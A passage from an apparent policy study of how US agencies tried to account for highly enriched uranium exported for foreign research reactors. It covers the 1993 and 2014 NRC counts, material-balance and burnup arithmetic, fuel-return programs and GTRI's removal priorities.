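| The estimates did not match | 6 | At least one figure was wrong, incomplete or on a different basis |
| The partner did not respond in time | 8 | Nothing about the material, because there was no comparison |

The agencies matched 22 of the 36 cases, or 61 percent, but those cases accounted for very little of the uranium. If the 1,160 kilograms was the total for the 22 matching cases, they averaged about 53 kilograms each and the other 14 averaged nearly 1,200. The agencies could apparently match many small holdings but not most of the large ones.

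Much of the unverified uranium must have gone to Europe. In the department's export history, only about 4.5 tonnes of HEU went first to countries outside EURATOM, far less than the 16.3 tonnes the agencies could not verify. A complete reply from EURATOM, listing its holdings by country and facility, could have changed the result more than replies from all the small holders combined.

### What "not verified" means

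The 16,340 kilograms of unverified HEU includes the holdings of partners that did not reply in time, however good their records and security were. The figure is therefore not evidence that this amount was missing.

A mismatch does not show that a partner had lost anything. The American estimate could easily have been too high because of unreported burnup, and some of the unverified uranium may no longer have existed. GAO did not report the size of the six differences or the tolerance the NRC allowed, so a mismatch could have been a few kilograms or several hundred.

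Some differences are hard to resolve even when a partner cooperates. In *Disposition of Certain U.S. Exports of High Enriched Uranium*, a presentation about a later count, NRC safeguards analyst Hanks (2015) listed several continuing sources of uncertainty. They included transfers between countries, losses and waste, consumption in reactors, and downblending (mixing HEU with less enriched uranium until it becomes LEU). Some holders had also mixed American HEU with HEU from other suppliers. Once a plant dissolves the two together, nobody can measure which part of the product is American, so the plant's accountants have to divide the total on paper. National secrecy laws could also prevent a holder from sharing information.

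In January 1993 the United States had confirmed the location of less than a tenth of the HEU that it believed was still abroad. The comparison could therefore have missed fuel that had been stolen from the unverified holdings or that a government had transferred without consent, though the figures give no reason to assume that either had happened.

According to GAO, the agencies verified the 6.6 percent by comparing the NRC's estimates with the partners' estimates, not by having inspectors count fuel elements. A match was good evidence that both governments had the same quantity on their books, but it did not necessarily show where the fuel was stored, whether it was irradiated or whether it was still there on the day of the reply.

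For a removal program, "verified" and "not verified" are therefore too coarse as inventory categories. A planner would need to remind the 8 partners that had not answered, have someone go through the transactions behind the 6 mismatches, and still get details of site and condition for the 22 matches. Combining the first two groups produces an alarming percentage but doesn't show which task to do first.

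### No follow-up for two decades

The NRC reported in 1993 that work was under way to resolve the mismatches. Officials from the department, the NRC and NMMSS told GAO during its 2010–2011 audit that no further report had followed. NMMSS staff knew of no later effort to reconcile the estimates with partners' reports, and GAO found no sign that anyone had updated the balances or completed a full accounting.

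Some of the work may have continued through the annual exchanges. By December 1994 the department had begun its first reconciliation with Japan. GAO did not say whether this was connected to the 1993 exercise, and a comparison with one country did not answer Congress's questions about all the countries. Schumer was still interested in the subject, and he and Senator John Glenn had requested the 1994 GAO audit that described the tracking system's limitations.

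The NRC had estimated that a thorough reconciliation might take several months beyond the deadline. Congress did not get another count until January 2014, after a new law ordered one. NRC chairman Allison Macfarlane wrote in her letter submitting the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Current Disposition of Highly Enriched Uranium Exports* (2014) that it built on the 1993 report. The new count covered only HEU exported as fuel or targets for research and test reactors.

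## Rebuilding the balance: the NRC's 2014 count of research reactor uranium

The NRC's second count of exported HEU began with a law about medicine. The American Medical Isotopes Production Act of 2012, which the President signed in January 2013 as part of the annual defense bill, dealt mainly with molybdenum-99, an isotope that hospitals rely on for imaging. Producers had long made it by irradiating pieces of HEU called targets, and the act laid out a timetable for ending US exports of HEU for that purpose. It also gave the NRC one year, instead of the 90 days allowed in 1992, to report what had become of the HEU that the United States had already exported for research and test reactors. The text, which appears in the National Academies' *Molybdenum-99 for Medical Imaging* (2016), repeated the four questions of the 1992 mandate, about the material's location, irradiation and use, and added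 three more:

- the year of export and of any return to the United States;
- the material's current physical and chemical form;
- whether its storage adequately protected it against theft and unauthorized access.

The question about form matters most to a removal program, because planners cannot choose a shipping cask or a processing plant without the answer.

Congress limited the count to HEU exported as fuel or targets for research and test reactors. The NRC counted about 22,600 kilograms, using records up to December 31, 2012. The Department of Energy's history gives a total 3,000 kilograms higher, even though it stops in 1996, because it covers civilian exports for all purposes. Subtracting one agency's figures from the other's would therefore be misleading.

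### Transactions and licenses

Hanks's NRC colleagues Brian Horn and Danielle Emche reported in 2015 that the staff had reviewed nearly 1,700 export and 1,400 import transactions and compared them with nearly 800 export licenses and license amendments. The average export was about 13 kilograms and the average return about 5.5 kilograms, so a few overlooked shipments could noticeably change a country's balance.

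Transaction records show the quantity that left the country, while licenses show the intended use, which the staff needed to separate reactor fuel from other exports. Licenses would have been a poor basis for the total because, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Exports of U.S. civilian HEU* (2019), the quantity shipped may not match the quantity licensed. But if a shipment had no matching license, or was much larger than its license allowed, the staff would know that one of the records needed checking.

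The NRC could not determine from American records what had happened to the fuel after delivery, so it turned to other agencies. These included GTRI, which supplied reports and technical advice and had completed its own reconciliation in June 2013. Hanks explained that the NRC relied on visits by US teams to foreign sites to judge security.

The NRC put country-specific details in a non-public annex because they included confidential information from foreign governments. Outsiders can check the arithmetic of the published totals but not the entries for each country.

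### The balance

A material balance starts with everything that went in and subtracts everything that the records can explain. The NRC's can be written as:

U = E − (R + H + D + W + B)

| Term | Meaning | HEU (kg) | Share of exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | Exported from the United States | about 22,600 | 100% |
| R | Returned to the United States | about 7,700 | 34% |
| H | Still held abroad as HEU | about 6,100 | 27% |
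| D | Downblended to LEU | more than 4,300 | 19% |
| W | Lost in dilute processing waste | about 500 | 2% |
| B | Burned up in reactors | at least 2,400 | 11% |
| U | Unreconciled | about 1,600 | 7% |

The five explained terms add up to 21,000 kilograms, which leaves 1,600 unexplained. The NRC's summary, quoted in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *US NRC releases report on the use of HEU in research reactors*, qualifies the figures for downblending and burnup with "more than" and "at least," so both are lower bounds.

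**Exports.** This term is uncertain even though the United States made the shipments itself, because about 95 percent of the exports took place before 1990, and they peaked in the late 1960s, when record-keeping was at its worst. In 1982 GAO put exports for research and test reactors at more than 16,000 kilograms, to 43 countries. The NRC's total is about 6,600 kilograms higher but covers only 35 countries and the IAEA, even though it counts countries that received the uranium through another country. Shipments after 1982 explain part of the increase in weight but cannot explain the fall in the number of countries, so the two counts must have used different definitions or records.

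About 80 percent of the returned HEU arrived before 1990. Most was irradiated fuel, and much of it came back between 1964 and 1988 under the Off-Site Fuels Policy, according to Breaking Energy, a news site that obtained the NRC's report through a freedom of information request. American plants received this fuel, so the United States had records from both ends of the journey. These records did not always match, as Savannah River's staff found when they rechecked their returns in 1982.

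**Holdings abroad.** Twenty countries still had American HEU within the scope of the count. Five held 95 percent of it, or about 5,800 kilograms, and the other 15 held an average of 20 kilograms each. Hanks reported that the 95 percent was in Europe and Canada and that 60 percent of the total was irradiated. About 2,400 kilograms was therefore unirradiated, the form that is easiest to steal.

Most of the evidence for downblending is in the files of foreign processing plants and can take decades to reach Washington. GAO reported in 2015 that GTRI had only recently confirmed the downblending of 1,240 kilograms of HEU at Dounreay in Scotland, although the work took place mainly in the 1980s and 1990s. GTRI also confirmed that Japan had downblended 112 kilograms but could not establish when. Some of the Dounreay material came from fast reactors and may fall outside the NRC's count. Still, the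 case shows that an American estimate can include more than a tonne of HEU long after it has been downblended.

Plants that reprocess fuel or extract medical isotopes leave some uranium in their waste. This uranium is hard to measure because the concentration is low and the volume is large. For example, 200,000 liters of liquid waste with 0.05 grams of uranium per liter contain 10 kilograms of uranium. If a laboratory measures the concentration as 0.06 grams per liter, the estimate rises to 12 kilograms.

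### How to calculate burnup

Nobody can weigh uranium that has already undergone fission. Operators usually calculate how much they have consumed from the heat the reactor has produced.

Each fission releases about 200 million electronvolts of energy, or 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules. A reactor running at 1 megawatt for a day produces 8.64 × 10¹⁰ joules, or one megawatt-day. That takes about 2.7 × 10²¹ fissions, which destroy 1.05 grams of uranium-235. About 0.2 grams more of uranium-235 captures neutrons without splitting and becomes uranium-236. A megawatt-day therefore uses up about 1.25 grams of uranium-235, but the total weight of uranium falls by only 1.05 grams.

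Suppose a fuel element contains 400 grams of uranium enriched to 93 percent. It is one of 25 identical elements in a 10-megawatt reactor, and each produces an equal share of the power, or 0.4 megawatts. After 375 days at full power, the element has produced 150 megawatt-days.

| | Fresh element (g) | After 150 megawatt-days (g) |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 | 372 | 185 |
| Uranium-236 | 0 | 30 |
| Other uranium | 28 | 28 |
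| Total uranium | 400 | 243 |
| Enrichment | 93% | 76% |

The reactor has used up half of the uranium-235, so an operator would say the element has 50 percent burnup. But the total weight of uranium has fallen by only 157 grams, or 39 percent. An accountant who applied the 50 percent to the total weight would record a loss of 200 grams, overstating it by more than a quarter. The NRC's totals are in kilograms of HEU, not uranium-235, so the rest of the balance has to use the same unit.

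The element is still HEU, at 76 percent enrichment. Fuel that starts closer to the 20 percent threshold can fall below it. The same weight of uranium starting at 25 percent enrichment would end up at just under 19 percent after losing 30 percent of its uranium-235. The fuel would then be LEU even though no plant had downblended it. The NRC's published totals have no separate line for such fuel, so whoever compiles the accounts has to choose a term for it and use the same rule at every reactor.

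Fuel elements near the center of a reactor core usually burn faster than those at the edge. An accountant who divides the reactor's total output equally among the elements will therefore get the right total for the site but the wrong figures for individual elements. That is good enough for a national balance but not for deciding which elements can go into a particular cask. If the operating logs are lost, the accountant has to assume a typical burnup, which makes the total uncertain too.

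The same arithmetic can test whether the NRC's burnup total is plausible. Destroying 2,400 kilograms of uranium produces about 2.3 million megawatt-days of energy, roughly the output of twenty 10-megawatt reactors that each run 300 days a year for 38 years. That is a reasonable order of magnitude for a trade that began in the 1950s and supplied dozens of countries. A closer check would require the operating histories of the actual reactors.

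Matos (1994), in *Foreign Research Reactor Irradiated Nuclear Fuel Inventories Containing HEU and LEU*, forecast the stocks of irradiated US-origin fuel that 104 research reactors would have in 1996, 2001 and 2006. Such a forecast gives planners an early idea of the work ahead, but they need to replace it with each operator's records as reactors shut down, switch to LEU or run less than expected.

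### Why the errors end up in the last term

The NRC calculated the 1,600 kilograms as a remainder rather than measuring it, so the figure's accuracy depends on every other term in the balance. If reactors burned up 10 percent more uranium than the NRC estimated, burnup would rise by 240 kilograms and the remainder would fall by 15 percent, to 1,360 kilograms.

Errors in the other terms have the same effect. The percentages below are illustrative, not the NRC's.

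| Term | Assumed error | Change in the remainder (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Exported | 2% | 452 |
| Returned | 2% | 154 |
| Still abroad | 5% | 305 |
| Downblended | 5% | 215 |
| Waste | 20% | 100 |
| Burned up | 10% | 240 |

If these errors are independent and as likely to be high as low, some will cancel out. The usual way to combine them is to square each one, add the squares and take the square root of the sum, which gives about 660 kilograms, or 41 percent of the remainder. If they all pushed the remainder upward, they would account for 1,466 of the 1,600 kilograms. The export total contributes the most, even with an assumed error of only 2 percent, because it is much larger than the other terms.

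The real errors are probably not symmetrical, because the NRC gave lower bounds for downblending and burnup, and better information on either should make the remainder smaller. The returned fuel and the irradiated fuel still abroad together weigh about 11,400 kilograms. If those are weights after irradiation, and if all 2,400 kilograms of burnup took place in that fuel, it lost an average of roughly 17 percent of its uranium. An average loss of roughly 26 percent would eliminate the 1,600-kilogram remainder. The element in the example above lost 39 percent. Burnup could therefore explain the gap without unusual assumptions about how the reactors operated, although this does not establish that it did.

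Other mistakes make the remainder too small. Suppose country A sends 50 kilograms to country B, and B reports it, but the American estimate still counts it in A. The balance then counts the same uranium twice, as 100 kilograms held abroad. The extra 50 kilograms reduces the remainder and could hide an equal quantity that is unexplained elsewhere. A small remainder may result from good records or from large errors that offset each other.

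### Missing records, mixed uranium and secrecy

The NRC said it could not close the balance because it lacked historical records from some foreign countries and because of uncertainties inherent in the fuel cycle and in medical isotope production. Isotope producers dissolve uranium targets to extract molybdenum-99. Only a small part of the uranium undergoes fission, so most of it passes into the plant's process streams, where it is harder to count than in a fuel element.

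Hanks listed two kinds of mixing among the unknowns. Plants had combined American HEU with HEU from other suppliers, and they had combined research reactor HEU with HEU for other uses. In either case, the accounts depend on a convention as well as on measurement. Suppose a plant dissolves 60 kilograms of American HEU with 40 kilograms from another country. It then downblends half of the mixture and stores the rest. There are two ways to record the result:

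| | American HEU downblended (kg) | American HEU still in storage (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Divide each batch in proportion | 30 | 30 |
| Assign American HEU to downblending first | 50 | 10 |

Both rows account for all 60 kilograms, and no measurement could show that either is wrong. Errors appear if the two governments use different rules. If the plant's government reports 30 kilograms as downblended while another office lists 10 kilograms in storage, 20 kilograms are left unreconciled even though all the material is in the building. If the two swap rules, the balance contains 20 kilograms too many.

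Mixing research reactor fuel with other HEU creates this problem even when all the HEU is American. The NRC's export total never included the other HEU, so the NRC would have to exclude the matching share of the product from the rest of the balance. Even a plant with excellent records of its total stock might have had no reason to record the original purpose of each batch.

Secrecy causes a different problem, because the holder may know exactly what happened to the uranium but its country's laws may prevent it from telling the United States. The uranium then remains unreconciled in US records, although the holder's country has fully accounted for it. More archival work by the NRC would not help. The two governments would need an agreement on sharing the information, or the holder would have to provide a total that did not reveal the secret details.

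### The same calculation at a fuel plant

American fuel plants do a similar calculation for their own stocks. They call the remainder an inventory difference, or material unaccounted for. The NRC's *Licensed Fuel Facility Status Report* (1984) defines it as:

inventory difference = (beginning inventory + additions) − (ending inventory + removals)

The NRC's count fits this formula. The beginning inventory in 1957 was zero, and additions were 22,600 kilograms. Returns, downblending, waste and burnup removed 14,900 kilograms, and the ending inventory was 6,100 kilograms. The result is again 1,600 kilograms.

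A plant's figure is much stronger evidence, because its staff physically measure the ending inventory. In the 1980s, plants with significant quantities of HEU had to do this every two months. They also calculated a limit of error from the uncertainty in their measurements. If measurement uncertainty were the only cause, the difference should stay within that limit 19 times out of 20. The NRC required more thorough investigations the further the difference rose above the limit.

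In the second half of 1983, five of 22 inventories exceeded the limit, far more than measurement uncertainty alone would predict. Four of the five were apparent gains. At a Rockwell site in California, for example, workers dismantling contaminated areas recovered 722 grams of uranium-235 from filters and ducts. The uranium had been there all along but had already been taken off the books.

Inventory results at the Nuclear Fuel Services plant in Erwin, Tennessee, changed quickly. The August HEU inventory showed an apparent gain of 1,729 grams of uranium-235, and the October inventory showed an apparent loss of 2,808 grams. Both exceeded the limit of error. The company found the factors behind the August gain but could not completely explain the October loss. The December inventory showed another apparent loss of 1,212 grams, which was within the limit.

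The NRC warned that even an inventory difference of zero does not prove that nothing was stolen. A measurement error in the other direction could hide a theft, so inspectors also relied on guards, alarms and records of internal movements. This caution applies even more to the 1,600 kilograms, because that figure covers more than half a century and dozens of countries and was calculated without a measured ending inventory.

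### How worrying is 1,600 kilograms?

By the IAEA's measure, a country might be able to make a nuclear weapon from about 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in HEU. If the 1,600 kilograms of unreconciled uranium had the 73 percent average enrichment of the exports in the Department of Energy's history, it would contain about 1,170 kilograms of uranium-235, or 47 times the IAEA's figure. The comparison shows why Congress would care about the gap, but it is not an estimate of how many weapons someone could make from missing American uranium, because much of the 1,600 kilograms may have been burned, diluted or returned without a matching entry.

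Twenty-five kilograms is about a tenth of 1 percent of the uranium exported. To detect a loss of that size from the balance alone, the NRC would have to know the combined total of all the other terms to within a tenth of 1 percent. A 10 percent error in burnup is nearly ten times as large as that loss.

The NRC told Congress it had "neither any evidence to suggest nor any reason to believe" that anyone had stolen exported HEU or diverted it to non-peaceful uses. According to Breaking Energy, the NRC also said that no country had ever notified the United States of losing American HEU or failing to receive it, and that IAEA inspections provided further confidence. The unreconciled material was thought to be in the European Union. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security expert at Harvard, considered the gap more of a "housekeeping issue" than a serious security concern.

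The lack of reported losses is reassuring about thefts that a holder would have noticed, but a holder with poor records might not notice one. The belief that the uranium is in Europe is more reassuring, because EURATOM and the IAEA both apply safeguards there. However, that location is unconfirmed, and some of the uranium may no longer exist.

The 1,600 kilograms is not an upper limit on theft either, because the 6,100 kilograms that the NRC counted as present would include any stolen fuel that an operator still listed. For a removal program, the more useful figure is the roughly 2,400 kilograms of unirradiated HEU within that stock. This material is larger in quantity than the unreconciled amount, easier to steal than spent fuel, and attributed to countries that a removal team could approach.

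## From an estimate to a removal list

In the early 1990s the Department of Energy was deciding whether to resume taking back spent fuel from foreign research reactors. The previous policy had expired at the end of 1988 for HEU fuel and at the end of 1992 for LEU fuel (Galan and Jackson, 2019, *History of the U.S. Origin Program and its Current End State*). Before starting again, the department had to complete an environmental review, which required an estimate of how many fuel elements might arrive, of what type and from which countries. Argonne National Laboratory produced that estimate in December 1994.

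### The 1994 forecast

Matos's forecast covered 104 reactors in 41 countries. Much of the information came from reactor operators, who had answered questionnaires from the Department of Energy and the IAEA in 1993 and 1994. Argonne's program for converting reactors to LEU also had its own records of the reactors' fuel stocks and operations.

The operators' answers had different dates. Matos brought each reactor's stock forward to January 1996, when the new policy might begin, and then projected it to 2001 and 2006 on these assumptions:

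- most reactors would keep running for the ten years, and any with an announced closing date would produce spent fuel only until then;
- operators who shut down would want to ship the fuel in the reactor core as well as the spent fuel in their pools;
- reactors would produce no spent fuel during known long maintenance shutdowns;
- reactors that were converting would switch from HEU to LEU on an estimated date;
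- reactors under construction would count if they were due to start by the end of 1995;
- fuel from closed reactors would count if it was still in temporary storage.

| | January 1996 | January 2001 | January 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEU fuel elements | 9,215 | 10,641 | 11,215 |
| LEU fuel elements | 5,118 | 8,165 | 11,506 |
| All fuel elements | 14,333 | 18,806 | 22,721 |
| HEU before irradiation (kg) | 3,303 | 4,067 | 4,610 |
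| LEU before irradiation (kg) | 4,057 | 8,894 | 14,604 |

Most of the growth was in LEU. The department planned to accept LEU despite its lower risk because operators were reluctant to convert to it unless they had somewhere to send the spent fuel.

The total depended heavily on what the department chose to count. In October 1993 it had expected up to 15,000 elements from about 28 countries. The later forecast was about 50 percent larger, partly because more operators had asked to take part, and partly because it covered three more years of reactor operation and included the fuel in reactor cores.

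The number of elements is also a poor guide to the amount of uranium. Matos counted every rod in a Romanian reactor as an element, although the reactor used them in clusters of 25. The Romanian HEU rods held an average of about 44 grams of uranium each, while the HEU elements expected in France held about 1.2 kilograms each, or 26 times as much.

The weights in the table are for fresh fuel, but Matos also estimated how much uranium would be left after irradiation. In spent aluminum-based HEU fuel, the type most of the reactors used, the original 4,414 kilograms of uranium would fall to 2,960 by 2006, a loss of a third. An average loss of 26 percent would be enough to explain the 1,600 kilograms left unreconciled in the NRC's later balance. The forecast therefore makes burnup a more plausible explanation, though it covers only some of the same fuel.

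The forecast's omissions mattered more than any of its assumptions. It excluded fuel from fast reactors, other special-purpose reactors and several less common designs, because the United States had not accepted those types under the policy in force in 1988. In February 2004 the department's inspector general found that these limits put 12,300 kilograms of exported HEU outside the return program. According to GAO, the program covered only about 5,000 kilograms.

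### How much came back

The new return program began in May 1996. At first it accepted fuel that reactors used within the next ten years and allowed three more years to ship it. The government later extended both deadlines by a decade, and the shipping period ended on May 12, 2019. Galan and Jackson reported that by then 31 countries and Taiwan had sent back 10,606 fuel elements in 212 shipments.

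That is 47 percent of the number Argonne expected to exist by 2006, even though operators had 13 more years to send them. But Argonne was forecasting how much eligible fuel would exist, and participation was voluntary. The shortfall therefore does not measure the error in Argonne's estimate of the reactors' stocks, nor does it mean that 12,000 elements were missing.

Some of the largest holders had other options. France and Belgium accounted for about 1,960 of the 4,610 kilograms of HEU in the 2006 forecast. GAO found in 2004 that a Belgian operator was sending spent fuel to France, where a reprocessing plant diluted the HEU to LEU. The Netherlands had returned some of its fuel and had built a facility that could store the rest for 100 years. An inventory has to treat these cases differently, because only the stored material is still HEU.

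Cost was another obstacle. The department charged high-income countries up to $4,500 per kilogram of HEU, and their operators also paid for transport. It waived the fee for other countries and paid most of their transport costs.

By November 2004 the department had recovered 914 kilograms of HEU. Of the 34 countries with HEU in the program, 11 had returned all of it, another 11 had returned some and 12 had returned none. GAO also identified 11 countries with no plans to return all their remaining American HEU. Several of them later changed their minds:

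| Country | Position in 2004 | Later removals |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | No plans to return HEU; international rules barred the export of replacement LEU fuel | 12.4 kg in January 2010 |
| Turkey | Had only partly converted its reactor | 5.3 kg in January 2010 |
| South Africa | Was considering conversion | 5.8 kg in August 2011 |
| Mexico | Had enough HEU fuel for many years | 10.7 kg in early 2012 |
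| Austria | One operator could not afford transport | 1.2 kg in December 2012 |
| Jamaica | Had enough HEU fuel for many years | The reactor core in 2015 |

Iran and Pakistan were also on the 2004 list. Informal American approaches to both had failed, and neither appears in GAO's list of removals from April 2009 to December 2013.

A planner who had deleted the reluctant countries in 2004 would have had to put at least six of them back. It makes more sense to keep every holding on the list and record the owner's current position separately.

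"All HEU removed" also needs a definition. GTRI, the program that took over these removals, considered a country cleared once it had less than 1 kilogram of HEU left. That threshold makes sense for setting priorities, but an inventory still has to include the last few hundred grams.

### Eligibility and disposition pathways

Whether the United States will take a batch of HEU depends largely on whether an American site can legally and physically handle it. In 1996 the department agreed to accept two types of fuel that its sites' staff already knew how to manage: the aluminum-based fuel common in research reactors, and the uranium-zirconium hydride fuel of TRIGA reactors, a widely used design. It also agreed to accept targets from medical isotope production if they contained uranium enriched in the United States.

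Federal law requires an environmental review before the department brings such material into the country. The 1996 review covered only certain materials, so a dangerous batch of HEU could be ineligible just because it was in a kind of fuel the review had not covered. When the inspector general suggested a broader program in 2004, department officials told GAO that they would need more analysis, including of how to store the material. They decided to consider the additional fuels in a separate program to avoid delaying the extension of the existing one.

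An October 2007 memo from the Secretary of Energy created that separate program, known as the Gap program. It could accept other spent nuclear material if all of the following applied:

- it threatened national security;
- someone could use it in an improvised nuclear device;
- it presented a high risk of terrorist theft;
- there was no other reasonable way to keep it safe from theft or diversion.

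The program also accepted material from other suppliers. Its conditions require much more information than the 1996 rules do. A fuel drawing may be enough to identify a TRIGA rod, but judging the risk of theft requires knowledge of the site.

Eligible material also needs a site that can accept it. Fresh HEU generally goes to the Y-12 plant in Tennessee. Spent aluminum-based fuel goes to the Savannah River Site, and TRIGA fuel normally goes to Idaho National Laboratory. In 2019, however, Galan and Jackson reported that the laboratory could not accept TRIGA fuel and might not be able to for the foreseeable future. An inventory that listed such fuel only as "eligible" would have misled a planner looking for somewhere to send it.

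In 2011 GTRI told GAO that 12,400 of the 17,500 kilograms of HEU in its estimate were ineligible. More than 10,000 kilograms were in German, French and Japanese special-purpose reactor fuel that had no disposition pathway. Roughly 2,000 kilograms more, mainly in EURATOM countries, were in use or, in GTRI's view, adequately protected. A new treatment process could make the special-purpose fuel eligible, and fuel in use might become available when its reactor closed. A removal list should therefore give the reason material is ineligible and the date of that judgment.

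Eligibility can also expire. In DOE's *EIS-0218-SA-08* (2019), a supplement to the original environmental review, NNSA proposed accepting some fuel until May 12, 2029 through case-by-case exemptions. An operator might qualify by closing or converting an HEU reactor, by giving up a significant quantity of HEU, or by showing that events outside its control made it miss the 2019 deadline.

### The 2013 reconciliation

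Although GTRI had disclaimed responsibility for keeping an inventory, it completed one in June 2013 for HEU exported for civilian use. The report is classified, but GAO published its main totals two years later. More than 13,000 kilograms of US-origin HEU remained abroad, including:

| Category | HEU (kg) |
|---|---|
| Fresh | 3,526 |
| Irradiated and eligible for return | 1,771 |
| Irradiated and not eligible for return | 4,605 |
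| Sum of these categories | 9,902 |
| Reported total | more than 13,000 |

The categories add up to about 3,100 kilograms less than the total, which leaves almost a quarter of the inventory without a public breakdown. GTRI counted this HEU among the material that remained abroad, so the gap does not mean that GTRI had lost track of it.

GAO mentioned fresh HEU "and 1,771 kilograms of irradiated U.S.-origin HEU eligible for return," and the word "eligible" could apply to the fresh HEU too. If so, some of the missing 3,100 kilograms might be fresh HEU that the United States would not accept, such as fuel that a reactor still needed. Alternatively, GTRI may not have known whether some of the material had been in a reactor. Only the classified report could show whether either explanation is correct.

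The most important result for removal planning was the 3,526 kilograms of fresh HEU, about 1,100 kilograms more than the NRC's count implied for research and test reactors alone. GTRI officials said the reconciliation had identified significant quantities of material they could now address. The reconciliation did not cover plutonium produced abroad from American fuel.

### Turning the inventory into priorities

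GTRI already had a priority list from August 2010. For each stock of material, it first rated how attractive the material would be to someone building a weapon. It then added points for the site's security, the threat in the country and the location. Stocks in the most attractive class received the top priority, 1A, with any additional score from 0 to 6, so good security did not lower their priority. Stocks in the next class needed a score of at least 4 to receive priority 1B.

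By January 2015 GTRI had removed 18 of the 29 stocks in the top group. The sites of the other 11 still held more than 1,000 kilograms in total, an average of over 90 kilograms per stock. The 62 percent success rate is respectable, but it weights small and large stocks equally, so Congress cannot tell from it how much of the dangerous material GTRI has removed.

The 2010 list was also older than the reconciliation and could not take account of anything new in it. By May 2015, almost two years after completing the reconciliation, GTRI had still not given GAO a priority list based on it. It had only a general order of work:

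1. remove surplus fresh HEU or confirm its disposition;
2. do the same for irradiated HEU that was eligible for return;
3. look for disposition pathways for other irradiated HEU that might attract terrorists.

This order is a reasonable starting point because fresh HEU is easier to steal. But GAO noted that 16 of the 29 top stocks in 2010 were irradiated. Spent fuel is self-protecting only while it is dangerously radioactive, and the usual threshold is 100 rad per hour at 1 meter without shielding.

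After the first decade or so, most of the penetrating radiation comes from cesium-137, which loses half its activity every 30 years. A fuel element that gave off 400 rad per hour at that point would drop to the threshold 60 years later. Some fuel with lower burnup would reach it much sooner. An inventory that records fuel only as "irradiated" would not show this change, so planners also need the fuel's burnup and the date it left the reactor.

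The department agreed with GAO's recommendation to finish the priorities. It promised a new list by the end of September 2015 that would cover HEU from the United States, Russia and other suppliers.

In the fall of 2014 GTRI had also given GAO a list of 2,259 kilograms of nuclear material it wanted to remove or dispose of. Its goal for 2014 through 2019 was only 1,029 kilograms, 46 percent of the list, which officials considered a reasonable target. GTRI removed 134 kilograms in 2014 and would have needed to average 179 kilograms a year over the next five years to reach the goal.

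The goal could reasonably be smaller than the list, since a removal requires a willing owner, a cask and a place to send the material. But the program could have met its goal and still not addressed more than half of the list. A budget request that gave only the goal would have omitted the 1,230 kilograms that officials wanted to deal with but did not expect to reach.

### Credit for old downblending

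A late inventory also makes it hard to measure progress. In April 2009 President Obama announced an effort to secure all vulnerable nuclear material within four years. GAO calculated that GTRI's goal for the period to December 2013 was to remove or dispose of 1,201 kilograms of HEU and plutonium. GTRI exceeded that goal, but the two agencies disagreed about the margin.

| | Material (kg) |
|---|---|
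| Removed from foreign sites | 1,581 |
| Downblended in Argentina and Kazakhstan with GTRI's help | 35 |
| Total that GAO accepted | 1,616 |
| Downblending in Britain and Japan that GTRI had confirmed | 1,352 |
| Total including Britain and Japan | 2,968 |

GTRI wanted credit for the 1,352 kilograms because it had confirmed in 2013 that the HEU no longer existed. But Dounreay had downblended the fuel that made up almost all of the British portion long before the initiative began. It downblended fuel from its own fast reactor in 1985, from a German research center in 1993 and from a German fast reactor in 1997 and 1998. The date of the Japanese work was unknown. It was unclear whether GTRI had played an active part in either case, and GTRI said it had spent no money on finding and confirming the material.

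Suppose, for example, that a program's 2009 list contains 100 kilograms. Over the next four years, the program ships 20 kilograms to the United States and learns that a plant downblended another 30 in 1985. The list falls to 50 kilograms, so the program appears to have eliminated half of the material. In fact, it removed 20 of the 70 kilograms that existed in 2009, and the other 30 kilograms of the decrease are a correction to the starting figure.

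The correction was much larger than actual removals of American material. GAO's list of shipments shows that about 1,260 of the 1,581 kilograms left through a separate program for Russian-origin fuel. Another 257 kilograms left through the Gap program and 64 through the program for US-origin fuel. Even if all the Gap material had been American, the disputed 1,352 kilograms would have been more than four times what GTRI removed through the last two programs.

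GTRI's work still had value because someone had to establish that the HEU was gone so that planners would not keep looking for it. The department's wording was also ambiguous. Its budget requests set a goal for material "removed or disposed of," and the 2015 request explained that this could include confirming past disposals. But GAO was right to exclude the 1,352 kilograms from a measure of progress since 2009. An agency that wants credit for both kinds of work can report removals and corrections separately.

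### Why the published totals differ

Official estimates of American HEU abroad range from 6,100 to 17,500 kilograms, and estimates of how much the United States exported range from about 16,000 to 25,600 kilograms. Much of the variation exists because the agencies counted different things.

| Figure (kg) | Date of data | What it covers | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 16,000 | 1982 | Research and test reactors in 43 countries | Exports, according to GAO |
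| 17,500 | January 1993 | HEU of US origin | GAO uses it for both exports and the amount remaining abroad |
| 25,600 | September 1996 | All civilian uses | Exports, according to the Department of Energy |
| 12,400 | 2011 | Part of the 17,500 | HEU that was not eligible for return |
| 22,600 | December 2012 | Fuel and targets for research and test reactors | Exports, according to the NRC |
| 6,100 | December 2012 | The same fuel and targets | HEU still abroad, according to the NRC |
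| More than 13,000 | June 2013 | HEU exported for civilian use | HEU still abroad, according to GTRI |

The NRC's material balance reconciles its two figures except for 1,600 kilograms. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies attributes the Department of Energy's 25.6 tonnes to a 1996 report, so readers may mistake the figure for a separate estimate.

The 17,500-kilogram figure is harder to interpret. In the summary of its 2011 audit, GAO described it as the amount of HEU "estimated to have been exported," but in the main text GAO described it as the amount remaining overseas in January 1993. The second description is much more plausible. The United States had exported about 25,600 kilograms by 1996 and had received roughly 6,200 kilograms back from research reactors before 1990. That leaves about 19,400 kilograms before accounting for burnup or later returns, which is reasonably close to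 17,500.

Officials also seem to have kept using the 1993 figure long after it was out of date. In 2004, the estimates of HEU inside and outside the return program totaled 17,300 kilograms. In 2011, GTRI was still dividing 17,500 kilograms into eligible and ineligible material, although it had by then removed more than 1,240 kilograms of American HEU from 24 countries and territories. (Dounreay downblended a different 1,240 kilograms.) The 12,400 kilograms may therefore be a share of the 1993 stock rather than of the smaller amount that remained in 2011.

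Public information is not enough to reconcile the 12,400 kilograms with the 2013 results. GTRI listed 4,605 kilograms of irradiated HEU as ineligible in 2013. Adding all 3,100 kilograms without a published category would bring the total to only about 7,700. Rule changes, burnup and better records could all have contributed to the decline, but GAO did not say how much each accounted for.

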